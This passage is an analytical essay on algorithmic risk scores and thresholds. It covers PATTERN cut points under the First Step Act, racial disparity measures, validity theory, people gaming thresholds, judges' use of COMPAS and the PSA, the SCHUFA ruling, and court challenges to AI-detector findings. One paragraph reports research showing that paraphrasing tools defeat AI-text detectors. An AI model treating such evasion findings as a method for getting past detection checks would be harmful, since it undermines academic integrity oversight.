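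The German law depends least on the measuring instrument, because two people with a stopwatch will usually agree. But 18 seconds of a song take only 14.4 seconds to play at 1.25 times the normal speed, and the law does not specify which figure counts. Kilobytes are a stranger choice, and they show that a quantity anyone can check may be a poor measure of how much somebody copied. The same photograph might take up 2,000 kilobytes at full quality and 100 after compression, so a user can get under the limit without removing anything from the picture.

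### What "low" is worth to a prisoner

A prisoner's overall PATTERN category is the higher of his general and violent risk categories. The Department of Justice describes the violent scale as a public safety check on early transfers.

Nearly half of federal prisoners cannot earn credits because of their crimes, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University. The others earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in "earning status", or 15 if they stay at "minimum" or "low" risk over two consecutive assessments. According to GAO, prisoners don't have to complete a programme to remain in earning status, but they can lose it by turning down a recommended one or by being in disciplinary segregation. The first 365 days of credit bring forward supervised release, when the prison term ends and supervision in the community begins. Further credits go towards prerelease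 custody in a halfway house or home confinement.

The category also determines whether prisoners can use what they earn, which matters more than the extra five days. A "medium" or "high" prisoner has to petition the warden, and the Bureau's rules require, among other things, three years without a disciplinary offence. GAO found that the Bureau approved 36 of the 304 petitions it received between February 2023 and February 2025, all from people rated "medium".

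Suppose Luis spends 600 days in earning status. At the higher rate he earns 300 days of credit and can leave prison up to that much sooner, while at the lower rate he earns 200 days that he will probably never be able to use. On the men's general scale, where "low" ends at 39 points, scoring 40 instead of 39 could keep him in prison about ten months longer.

### The Attorney General moves the lines

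The line at 39 replaced an earlier one. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives an earlier set of cut points for PATTERN 1.3, the current version of the tool.

| Men's general scale | December 2021 | Since May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| "Minimum" | 11 or less | 5 or less |
| "Low" | 12 to 32 | 6 to 39 |
| "Medium" | 33 to 44 | 40 to 54 |
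| "High" | 45 or more | 55 or more |

PATTERN's developers had described their original lines as multiples of the average recidivism rate. "High" began at 1.66 times the average in the first version and 1.5 times in the second. But the Institute's consultants noticed that the share of prisoners in each category had barely changed between versions. They concluded that the developers had apparently chosen the multiples to produce those shares, which would mean the lines came largely from a decision to keep the categories the same size. For version 1.3, the consultants drew lines that reproduced those shares as closely as possible.

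In April 2022 the Attorney General replaced the cut points for general recidivism and kept those for violent recidivism. The Department's stated goals were to give people more opportunities to earn credits, reduce the effects of racial and ethnic disparities, and maintain public safety. It did not argue that the earlier cut points had measured risk wrongly, and the change did not alter anyone's score.

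Four hypothetical men show what the change did. Two are Tom and Carl, whom the two scales ranked in opposite orders. The third, Luis, is 34 and has a moderate record, a high school diploma and an untreated drug problem. The fourth, Frank, is 55 and has a short record, a diploma and no drug problem. Neither Luis nor Frank has a history of violence.

| | General score | Old general category | New general category | Violent score | Category that counts now |
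|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luis | 35 | "Medium" | "Low" | 16, "low" | "Low" |
| Tom | 39 | "Medium" | "Low" | 34, "high" | "High" |
| Carl | 52 | "High" | "Medium" | 21, "low" | "Medium" |
| Frank | 7 | "Minimum" | "Low" | 2, "minimum" | "Low" |

All four men changed category on the general scale, but only Luis gains credits. Tom gains none because of his result on the violent scale, and Carl gains none because he is still in the higher-risk group. Frank moved from "minimum" to "low", which earns him the same credits.

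Until May 2022 the Bureau used version 1.2-R, which ended the "low" category at 30 and assigned different points to many facts. In practice, then, a man's category could change because of the new weights, the new cut points or both. The Department's projections isolate the effect of the cut points by applying both sets to version 1.3 scores.

By those projections, the share of men in the two lower categories rose from 44.0 to 55.2 percent, and the recidivism rate in that group rose from about 23 percent, judging by the Institute's figures, to 28.1 percent. If both sets of figures are right, about half of the men added to the group were arrested again or returned to custody within three years. Under the threshold formula, treating such men as low-risk makes sense only if wrongly delaying a man's release is about as bad as wrongly speeding it up. That position is defensible, especially since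 PATTERN counts drunk driving and technical violations as recidivism, but the Department never stated a ratio between the two harms, so readers have to infer it.

The Brennan Center objects that the cut points on the violent scale were left unchanged, although about 80 percent of men rated "medium" on that scale are not arrested for a violent crime within three years. The violent scale now blocks more people. Under cut points like the earlier ones, it alone put 1.1 percent of men in the higher-risk group. The National Institute of Justice's figures for men released in fiscal 2019 imply that the share is about 4.6 percent under the current cut points.

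The Brennan Center also says that turning a PATTERN score into a category "is a policy judgment". Defenders of neutral measurement can agree, since they have always treated setting thresholds as a human decision. The 2022 revision is one of their best examples, because an identifiable official changed the cut points for published reasons and the scores stayed the same. They have more difficulty explaining the preceding years, when consultants carried old category sizes forward and the resulting cut points looked like part of the statistics.

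### Ratio or difference

Whether the new lines reduced racial disparity depends on how one measures it. The shares below are the Department's projections for the general scale.

| Men | Old lines | New lines |
|---|---|---|
| White men rated "minimum" or "low" | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| Black men rated "minimum" or "low" | 31.7% | 43.1% |
| Difference | 24.0 points | 22.1 points |
| White share divided by Black share | 1.76 | 1.51 |
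| Black share divided by white share, "medium" or "high" | 1.54 | 1.64 |

The Department's table gives the new ratio of white to Black men as 1.42, but 65.2 divided by 43.1 is 1.51. The other new ratios for men don't match their shares either. For Native American men, for example, the table gives 1.70, but the shares give 1.93. The ratios for women do match, so the men's ratios may be left over from an earlier set of proposed cut points.

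Even with the arithmetic corrected, a supporter can point out that white men used to be 76 percent more likely than Black men to be in the lower-risk group and are now 51 percent more likely. A critic can reply that Black men used to be 54 percent more likely than white men to be in the higher-risk group and are now 64 percent more likely. Both are right because the lower-risk share grew by 36 percent for Black men and 17 percent for white men, while the higher-risk share shrank by 17 percent for Black men and 21 percent for white men.

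The difference does not depend on which group one counts. Out of every 1,000 men of each race, 240 fewer Black men than white men used to qualify as lower-risk, and now 221 fewer do. The improvement is real but small. The difference seems the fairest summary of a policy that grants a benefit person by person, though someone who cares most about how the burden of a "high" or "medium" label falls could reasonably prefer the last row of the table. The figures also leave out the violent scale, which rates Black men "medium" or "high" more often than white men and probably cancels some of the gain, as it did for Tom.

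### Credits that the Bureau does not apply

The benefits of a lower category also depend on whether the Bureau delivers them. GAO found that the Bureau had applied all the credits of 98 percent of the people who could have moved to supervised release by the end of 2024. But of the 29,934 people who could have transferred to prerelease custody between March 31 and December 31, 2024, the Bureau did not fully apply the credits of 21,190, or 71 percent. Some moved late, and others were still in prison at the end of the year.

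Staff at all four prisons GAO visited mainly blamed a shortage of halfway house beds. Officials also mentioned staff workloads, unresolved legal holds from other authorities, and planning rules under which the paperwork started too late. GAO's *Bureau of Prisons* (2026) also reports that the Bureau does not know how many people it should already have moved to halfway houses. In September 2026 the Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced an office that will oversee how staff calculate credits.

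Prisoners also dispute which days count toward credit. BOP Reform's *At Lompoc, which days count before someone arrives?* (2026) describes how Dustin Chase arrived at his assigned prison 591 days after his sentencing. The government argued that his claim covered only 123 of those days, but the judge read it as covering the whole period and ordered a new calculation. Over 591 days, the "low" rate gives about 95 more days of credit than the "medium" rate, while counting the whole period instead of none of it could add almost 300 days at the "low" rate. For someone in Chase's position, the rule on which days count could therefore matter more than the risk score.

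Wrongly rating someone "medium" does less harm if that person would have waited for a bed anyway. An Attorney General who chose a threshold by weighing the harms of errors under the statute alone would therefore overestimate this harm.

### Are consequences part of validity?

The American psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity* (1989) that testers cannot judge a score's validity without considering the interpretations and actions it supports, including their social consequences. In his view, a harmful consequence counts against validity only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement, such as a score that misses part of the construct or picks up something irrelevant to it. People sometimes misread him as saying that any harmful result makes a test invalid.

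Suppose Black prisoners stay in prison longer because of their PATTERN scores. For Messick, whether this counts against the scores' validity would depend on why the scores are higher. If heavier policing has inflated them, the longer stays result from poor measurement. If the scores accurately reflect a difference in reoffending, the longer stays may still be unjust, but they do not by themselves make the scores invalid.

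W. James Popham, an American testing expert, replied in *Consequential Validity* (1997) that test developers and users should examine consequences but keep them out of the definition of validity. People can put an accurate score to bad use, and calling the score invalid then misidentifies the problem. The 2022 revision illustrates his point. Luis's 35 points and his chance of arrest stayed the same, yet his likely release date changed by months. It would be odd to say that the Attorney General had made Luis's score more or less valid.

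In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom and two colleagues separated a test's validity from its use even more sharply. In their view, a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores, regardless of what people do with the results. A thermometer is valid by this standard because heat makes the mercury rise.

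Defenders of neutral measurement may welcome this definition, but PATTERN fits it badly. Young men get extra points for their age, but their risk of reoffending did not cause them to be young. The score combines facts that predict an arrest, so it is useful but is not a measurement in Borsboom's sense. A plagiarism percentage fits better because copying text causes matches, although stock phrases cause them too.

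Much of this dispute is about terminology, since all three positions allow for examining the consequences. Popham's usage is clearer for legal purposes because it lets a judge accept that a score is accurate and still ask whether it justifies ten more months in prison. But both his separation and Borsboom's become harder to maintain once people know the score has consequences and start trying to change it.

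### What people do when they know the line

Colombia has used a poverty score since the 1990s to decide who qualifies for social programmes. Interviewers asked households about housing, education and possessions, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100. In cities, families with 47 points or fewer qualified for many benefits. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover examined interviews from 1994 to 2003 in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011). At first, the number of families at each score changed smoothly around 47. After local officials learned the formula in the late 1990s, far more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it.

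Poverty does not stop abruptly at 47 points, so the cliff is strong evidence that people were altering answers. It was steeper in places with close mayoral elections, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. Before the formula leaked, a family with 46 points was probably a little poorer than one with 49. Afterwards, its lower score might only have reflected an official's help. By Borsboom's own test, the consequence had therefore damaged the measurement itself, because something other than poverty was now causing differences in the scores. The damage was worst around the cut point, where accuracy mattered most.

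Writers can change their own scores. Suppose an Indian student has a 20,000-word thesis with 2,400 matching words, or 12 percent. Rewording 400 of them would lower the score to 10 percent and remove the penalty, even if the student never credited the source. A tool that ignored every exact match of up to 14 words would be even easier to beat. A student could copy 300 words, replace every fifteenth one, and score zero with 280 copied words left.

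Some researchers seem to reword text to get past plagiarism checks. In *Tortured phrases* (2021), Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues collected bizarre expressions from published papers, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "colossal information" for big data. They suspected that the writers had used paraphrasing software. The phrases can't prove the motive, and some may come from bad translation, but it is hard to see why a computer scientist would otherwise replace the name of the field.

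Rewriting can defeat AI-text detectors as well. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues (2023) built a paraphrasing model and ran machine-written text through it. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the share caught by the detector DetectGPT fell from 70.3 to 4.6 percent. Newer detectors may resist paraphrasing better, and the experiment did not measure how many students try it. But if many do, a low score will partly reflect skill with a paraphrasing tool, and honest students with a predictable style will make up a larger share of those above the threshold.

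A response to a threshold spoils the measurement only if it changes the score without changing the construct being measured. A student who lowers a similarity score by adding quotation marks and sources has fixed the problem the score was meant to reveal. The First Step Act is also designed to get prisoners to respond, by taking programmes that make them less likely to reoffend.

PATTERN takes 3 points off a man's general score for one completed programme, and 2 or 4 points for a drug treatment course. These may well help him stay out of prison. But the tool also takes off a point for work in the prison system's factories, and the Institute's definition counts anyone who worked there for at least one day. A man with 40 points could therefore move from "medium" to "low" after one day's work. GAO also notes that some courses that lower the score, such as adult continuing education, are not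 among the programmes the Bureau recognizes as reducing recidivism.

Staff respond to incentives too. A prisoner who turns down a recommended programme is supposed to stop earning credits. Staff at one prison told GAO that the Bureau's headquarters had described deciding whether someone had declined as subjective, and that they could instead put him at the bottom of the waiting list, where he would keep earning. This may be humane, and it affects his credits rather than his PATTERN score, but it makes the Bureau's records of programme participation less reliable.

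Publishing the formula makes such responses easier. Colombia's cliff appeared after officials learned how the score worked, and any prisoner can look up how PATTERN scores a day's work. Keeping the formula secret would make such responses harder, but it would also prevent prisoners from checking their own scores, and Rudin and colleagues objected to COMPAS for that reason. PATTERN is somewhat harder to manipulate because much of its score comes from age and criminal records, which prisoners cannot change, though Gerchick and Buskey want changeable facts to count for more.

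The programme weights come from people who left prison between 2009 and 2013, years before any of these credits existed. People who signed up then may have been unusually determined to change, whereas someone who signs up now may mainly want to lower his score from 41 to 38, and he gets the same 3 points off. The reviews that the National Institute of Justice had published by August 2024 cover only people released before the Bureau began using PATTERN, so they cannot show whether those 3 points still predict as much as they did.

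## Whether the human still decides

The parole board could release Daniel Ross six months early despite his score of 7 if it gave written reasons. The claim that AI measures and humans decide depends on powers like this one. But if the board kept everyone with a 7 in prison and released everyone with a 6, the cut point would determine who was released, even though board members signed every decision.

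### Three tests of deciding

One test is whether a different score would have changed the outcome. Nobody can repeat Ross's hearing with a lower score, but researchers can compare people just above and just below a cut point, or show judges the score in some cases and withhold it in others. Finding that scores affect outcomes does not prove that judges have stopped deciding, since a judge who learns something useful from a score should sometimes change her mind. It is more worrying if nothing about the case except the score could change the outcome.

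Another test is whether the person affected can see and question how the score came about. Green describes a New York prisoner who lost his bid for parole in 2016 because a rehabilitation coordinator had answered "yes" to a question on a form about whether he had notable disciplinary issues. He had not broken a prison rule in ten years. A prisoner can point out such a mistake only if he sees the answers, and to correct for it the parole board must also know how much the answer affected the score.

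The last test is how hard it is for an official to depart from the score. She may have to write out her reasons, or explain to voters why she released a man whom the county's software had rated dangerous.

The outcome and cost tests together separate four arrangements.

| | When the outcome follows the score | Cost of departing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | When the official finds the score persuasive | None | A judge reads a score and sets bail as she thinks best |
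| Default | Unless the official steps in | A little effort | A release form arrives with the recommended box already ticked |
| Presumption | Unless the official has a good reason | Reasons that others can review | Ross's parole board |
| Determination | Always | The rules allow no departure | PATTERN's categories set how fast an eligible prisoner earns credits |

Whether people can see how a score was produced is a separate question from whether the score is binding, because a score can be secret but advisory, or published but binding. However, an official who cannot see how the score was produced can only trust it or ignore it, which limits how well she can use her freedom to decide.

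The legal form does not reliably show what happens in practice. If Ross's board released 60 of every 100 prisoners rated "high", the presumption against them would be weak, but if it released only one, the presumption would in effect be a determination. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about what officials do.

### Defendants on either side of a line

The economist Bo Cowgill tested whether COMPAS labels influence judges in Broward County, Florida, using data that ProPublica had collected. Two defendants with almost the same raw score can receive different labels if the cutoff falls between their scores. If judges ignored the labels, their treatment of defendants would change smoothly across the cutoff. A sudden jump there suggests that the label itself made a difference.

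Cowgill found a jump in how harshly judges treated defendants at the score thresholds for "medium" and "high" risk. According to Green, judges penalized Black defendants more than white defendants for scoring just above these thresholds. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calls the threshold effect non-trivial, but it also identifies a processing error in ProPublica's data and leaves open whether Cowgill corrected it.

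*Algorithms in Judges' Hands* (Bahl, Topaz and colleagues) uses more than 10,000 court records from the same county, from before and after it adopted COMPAS. After adoption, people with low scores were much less likely to be sentenced to confinement than similar people had been before, and people with high scores were much more likely. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because their scores differed. This comparison relies on the researchers' model of everything else that influenced sentences, so it is weaker evidence than a jump in outcomes at a score threshold.

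Virginia began using risk scores in its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. Nonviolent offenders with low enough scores were recommended for diversion, a sentence without jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that people who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people who just missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. For sex offenders, scoring above certain cutoffs raised the top of the recommended sentence range. Those just above a cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below it, and their sentences were 34 percent longer.

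Judges diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for diversion, but a recommendation can influence judges who usually reject it. Suppose people who score below a threshold are recommended for diversion, and judges divert 46 of every 100 people just below it and 40 of every 100 just above it. The recommendation has changed about six outcomes per 100, even though judges went against it in 54.

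The judges' departures tended to favour young defendants. Youth raises the risk score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the actual increase was 4 points. The judges were pursuing a goal that the score left out, as defenders of neutral measurement expect humans to do.

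The same freedom also allowed unequal treatment. Racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) reports similarly mixed results from a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. Low-risk offenders spent less time in jail, but judges still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

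Virginia's judges seemed to use the scores less over the years. Stevenson and Doleac report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration in the version of their study published in 2024.

### When only the recommendation changes

A score often comes with a recommendation, such as release without bail. Judges in Kentucky already had predictions of whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The method for calculating risk stayed the same, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction.

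Albright compared changes for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who received a lenient recommendation, with changes for high-risk defendants, who did not. Decisions without money bail rose by 50 percent in the first two groups. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, so part of that rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, she attributes to the recommendation itself a 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient decisions for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

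She also looked at defendants with misdemeanour charges and no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the risk level added no information. The rate of lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. Before 2011, a judge who released someone without money bail took the blame alone if he then committed a crime. Afterwards, she could point out that she had followed the recommendation. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has larger consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. The Kentucky results fit this explanation, though they do not directly show what the judges were thinking.

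The predictions stayed the same, which is the important fact for the neutrality debate. Albright calls a recommendation "the result of a normative mapping from predictions to actions". Someone in Kentucky decided that moderate risk did not justify money bail, and that value judgment changed decisions that judges officially still controlled. Officials can also use the same method to make decisions harsher. Green reports that in 2017 US immigration authorities altered their risk tool to recommend detention in every case. Albright cites Hausman's finding that the agency's release rate fell by half after it removed recommendations to release. But the predictions changed at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall the recommendations caused.

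### Two randomized trials

Randomly choosing which cases come with a score avoids many of these difficulties. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge a printout from the PSA, a pretrial tool, if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd. The printout showed the tool's three scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court.

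Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first 1,891 cases with a year of follow-up. Judges granted signature bonds in 705 of 943 cases (about 75 percent) without the PSA printout and in 705 of 948 (about 74 percent) with it. The researchers concluded that the PSA had little overall effect, although it may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

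A later trial covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports how often judges there went against the tool, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the same measure for Dane County. Each percentage in the table is a share of all cases in its column.

| | Dane County, no score | Dane County, score | Utah, no score | Utah, score |
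|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | about 42% | about 48% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

In the first column, judges agreed with a recommendation they had never seen in 70 percent of cases. How often judges agree with a score is therefore poor evidence of whether they defer to it or ignore it. Showing judges the score raised agreement by about 6 percentage points in both places.

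The table also shows how the score could affect decisions in Dane County without changing the overall rate of signature bonds. Some decisions became more lenient and others harsher, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out. In Utah, almost all the shift was towards leniency. Among defendants for whom the tool recommended release, the share who had to post cash bail fell from about 80 to 72 percent.

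By these numbers, the PSA was advice in both places, but defendants had very different chances to question it. In Dane County, judges held a hearing where a defence lawyer could speak. In Utah, judges decided alone from an online file containing the charges, a police officer's sworn account and perhaps the score, without hearing from the defendant or his lawyer. The Utah judge could check the score's inputs, but the defendant could not object to them before the first decision about his release.

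Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the score improved decisions in Dane County. They counted a decision as correct if the judge required cash bail from people who would otherwise have missed court or committed a crime, and released the rest. By this measure, the PSA did not make judges more accurate, and following its recommendation in every case would generally have been worse. By contrast, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of judges in another bail system did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while 10 percent did better. The two results come from different courts and tools, so they can both be right, but neither supports a general rule that overriding a score corrects its mistakes.

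### Judges who ignore the score

Pennsylvania spent ten years developing a risk tool for sentencing, and its judges barely use it. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges, as well as probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool and called it "useless" and "a waste of time". In its own initial analysis, the commission found that the tool had no effect on sentencing.

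Even judges who strongly supported risk assessment disliked this tool, which suggests they weren't just protecting their authority. Pruss blames the way the state introduced it. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed the most disputed parts, and judges saw only a small box that read "Additional Information" if the defendant was at low or high risk and "NA" otherwise. The first message was a suggestion to order a report on the defendant's background, but counties already had their own practices for ordering these reports, and judges were poorly informed about the tool. Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, and she suspects they knew more about risk tools than most of their colleagues.

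Other courts have also often departed from their tools. Green reports that judges in Cook County, Illinois, diverged from the pretrial tool 85 percent of the time and released far fewer people than it recommended. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), judges thought aloud as they read PSA reports. They concentrated on the details of each defendant and sometimes doubted the score, for example in domestic violence cases. One judge described deferring to the recommendation when the scores were very high or very low.

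*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) points out that relying on a score can also undermine a judge's legitimacy if the score misrepresents someone's risk. A judge therefore has reason to cite a score to protect herself from blame when it seems plausible, and to avoid relying on it when it doesn't.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research from several fields and concludes that such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi selected the studies by judgment rather than by an exhaustive search. One of the exceptions is *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, in which Sloan, Naufal and Caspers compared people booked into jail just before and just after a score was introduced. Judges then released more people without a financial bond and detained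 fewer before trial, mainly because poor defendants were treated differently.

Judges, then, often still decide for themselves after seeing the score, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes for bad ones. But judges have secure positions, legal training and a tradition of independence. A junior lecturer reading a detector's report, or a clerk processing loan applications, may find it much harder to go against a score.

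### *Loomis* and the judge's own word

The leading American case on such scores is *State v. Loomis*, which Wisconsin's supreme court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its formula secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool should not have used his sex as a factor.

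The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. COMPAS also cannot be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must explain what independently supports the sentence. Reports containing a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings that the formula is a trade secret, that scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies have raised questions about racial bias, that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that its makers had not designed it for sentencing.

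By the tests above, the court required COMPAS to remain advice. But its check was weak. The supreme court accepted the sentencing judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and a judge may sincerely believe that and be wrong. The Kentucky results are better evidence of the scores' influence than any judge's recollection, though they are averages and could not show whether the score affected Loomis's own sentence.

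The court also readily accepted that Loomis could question the score, though he could check only the facts that went into it and not the weights. Nairobi Law Monthly's *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* notes that he could object to the use of gender only because he knew about it. The court rejected that objection because including gender made the tool more accurate. Loomis had no similar chance to dispute how much weight COMPAS gave to his age or criminal record. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

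### When the score is the decision

The EU's highest court took a different approach in December 2023. After a lender turned her down, a German woman asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, which is a commercial version of the argument that measurement is neutral.

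The case depended on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

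The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court reasoned that if only the refusal counted as a decision, people would be left unprotected, because the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

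The phrase "draws strongly" is a legal way of asking whether a different score would have changed the outcome. The answer depends on what lenders do with scores rather than on who signs the letter. The Court did not specify how strong the reliance must be. A lender that refuses 98 percent of applicants below a line clearly draws strongly on the score, but it is harder to tell for one that refuses 70 percent after a brief look at each file. The trials in Wisconsin and Utah show the difficulty, because agreement with a score overstates its influence when the human would have reached the same conclusion anyway.

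A further ruling in February 2025 made it easier to question a score. In a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. An agency that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

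In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The proposed text lists the conditions under which organizations may make fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It also specifies that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. The existing wording and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt such a change.

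Ross could not rely on Article 22 even if he lived in Germany, because a separate directive, with a similar rule against fully automated decisions, covers police and prisons. But the reasoning in SCHUFA could extend to universities. If a university punished nearly everyone above a certain AI-detection score, the detection company's calculation of that score might count as the decision, even though a committee had signed off on the punishment.

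### What tribunals wanted besides a detector score

Students have begun to challenge such findings in court. Adelphi University in New York found a student, Orion Newby, guilty of misconduct after Turnitin rated his paper 100 percent AI-generated. He took the university to court and won in January 2026. The court found that Adelphi had relied too heavily on Turnitin and had not given him the appeal that its procedures required, according to a brief machine-generated summary by the Chinese news site DoNews (2026). Newby had submitted results from several other detectors, all of which put the probability of AI writing at 0 percent. Those results show how much the accusation depended on which product the university had bought, though they do not prove that he wrote the paper.

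In the Netherlands, the Council of State, the highest court for disputes between students and universities, ruled on three cases in the summer of 2026. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) explains that the court requires solid evidence of AI fraud. In one case, a marketing student in Groningen submitted a thesis with invented details in its reference list. He admitted asking ChatGPT to reorganize the list, and he produced an earlier version without the errors. The university still found him guilty of fraud, partly because it concluded that AI had also made up three sources that were cited in the main text but missing from the list.

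The judge searched online for the three sources and found a relevant publication for each, with the right author and year. The court cleared the student, but the other two students lost. Such a search is unusual, because Dutch judges in these cases normally check whether the university followed its rules.

On October 29, 2026, the Dubai Court of Cassation upheld a university's dismissal of a master's student. As Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*, the student argued that AI-detection software was too unreliable to prove misconduct. The court held that doubts about detectors did not invalidate the other evidence. An expert appointed by the appeal court had examined the student's thesis on international dispute resolution law and found inaccurate references and nonexistent judicial rulings. The university's investigator had also concluded that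 the student had copied material without proper credit.

In both Groningen and Dubai, the outcome depended heavily on evidence that, unlike a detector's percentage, another person could check. Anyone with a law library can find out whether a cited ruling exists. But someone still has to interpret the result. An invented reference may mean that a machine wrote the thesis or only that it rearranged the reference list, and the student in Groningen needed his earlier draft to show which had happened.

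Reason reports that a University of Michigan student sued after being disciplined for unauthorized AI use, arguing that instructors could mistake writing traits related to her disabilities for signs of AI. Her punishment had been probation and a 1,000-word reflective essay. In July 2026 a federal judge ruled that she could not sue anonymously. Many students in her position would probably accept that punishment rather than attach their names to a public accusation of cheating, so judges may rarely review a detector's mistakes.

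### Does a risk score change the question?

In her 2021 article "Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion", Pruss argues that risk tools can affect sentencing even when judges are free to reject them. She is concerned with how using an algorithm changes people's idea of the task, whereas philosophers usually look for values in how people build it or set its threshold. She argues that risk algorithms presuppose legal formalism, the view that judges reach the right result by applying fixed rules to the facts, and that they blur the line between deciding whether someone is guilty and what should happen to them. At trial, the same questions apply to everyone charged with burglary, but sentencing has traditionally left more room for a person's circumstances and for disagreement about what punishment is for.

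Suppose a judge has to sentence Ross. She could ask what he deserves, what his victims need, or whether prison would make him worse. A report that opens with his risk score makes the question of his risk seem to have a precise answer and leaves the others vague. Green similarly criticizes risk tools for presenting the work of criminal courts as a set of prediction tasks. The scores are also incomplete as predictions. Imai and colleagues point out in *Triage Score* that a score estimating what a defendant will do without bail doesn't show whether bail would prevent it.

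There is little evidence that judges have absorbed this way of thinking. Some of the judges Pruss herself interviewed ignored the tool, and Virginia's judges went on treating youth as a reason for mercy after the state told them it was a risk factor. Judges also considered how dangerous defendants were long before they had software to assess it. Her argument is more convincing about the institutions around judges. Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a risk tool in 2010, and officials, auditors and critics then spent years debating its error rates and categories.

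Defenders of risk tools reply that judges without scores also apply thresholds, which nobody can see. A judge who detains people only when she thinks they are risky enough is weighing wrongful releases against wrongful detentions, even if she has never thought of it that way. These private thresholds seem to vary widely. Nairobi Law Monthly puts release rates among judges without such tools between roughly 50 and 90 percent. In the trials, judges who had not seen a score released 75 percent of defendants without cash bail in Dane County and 18 percent in Utah. Differences in laws and cases explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. If a county publishes its threshold, defendants can at least dispute it.

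This reply is strong for bail, because the law commonly requires judges to consider whether a defendant will return to court or commit a crime. It is weaker for sentencing, because it assumes the judge was estimating a probability. When a Virginia judge spared a 19-year-old with a high score, she may have accepted that he was likely to offend again but thought he deserved less punishment than a man of 40. In that case, she was not using a more generous threshold for the young.

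## Proposals for separating measurement from value choices

A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score can allow for what the score leaves out, but she can't change the value choices its developers made. Several proposals would give those choices to people with the authority to make them, or at least make the choices public. If one of these proposals worked, a firm like the one that scored Ross could truthfully say that it only measures.

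### Probabilities without labels

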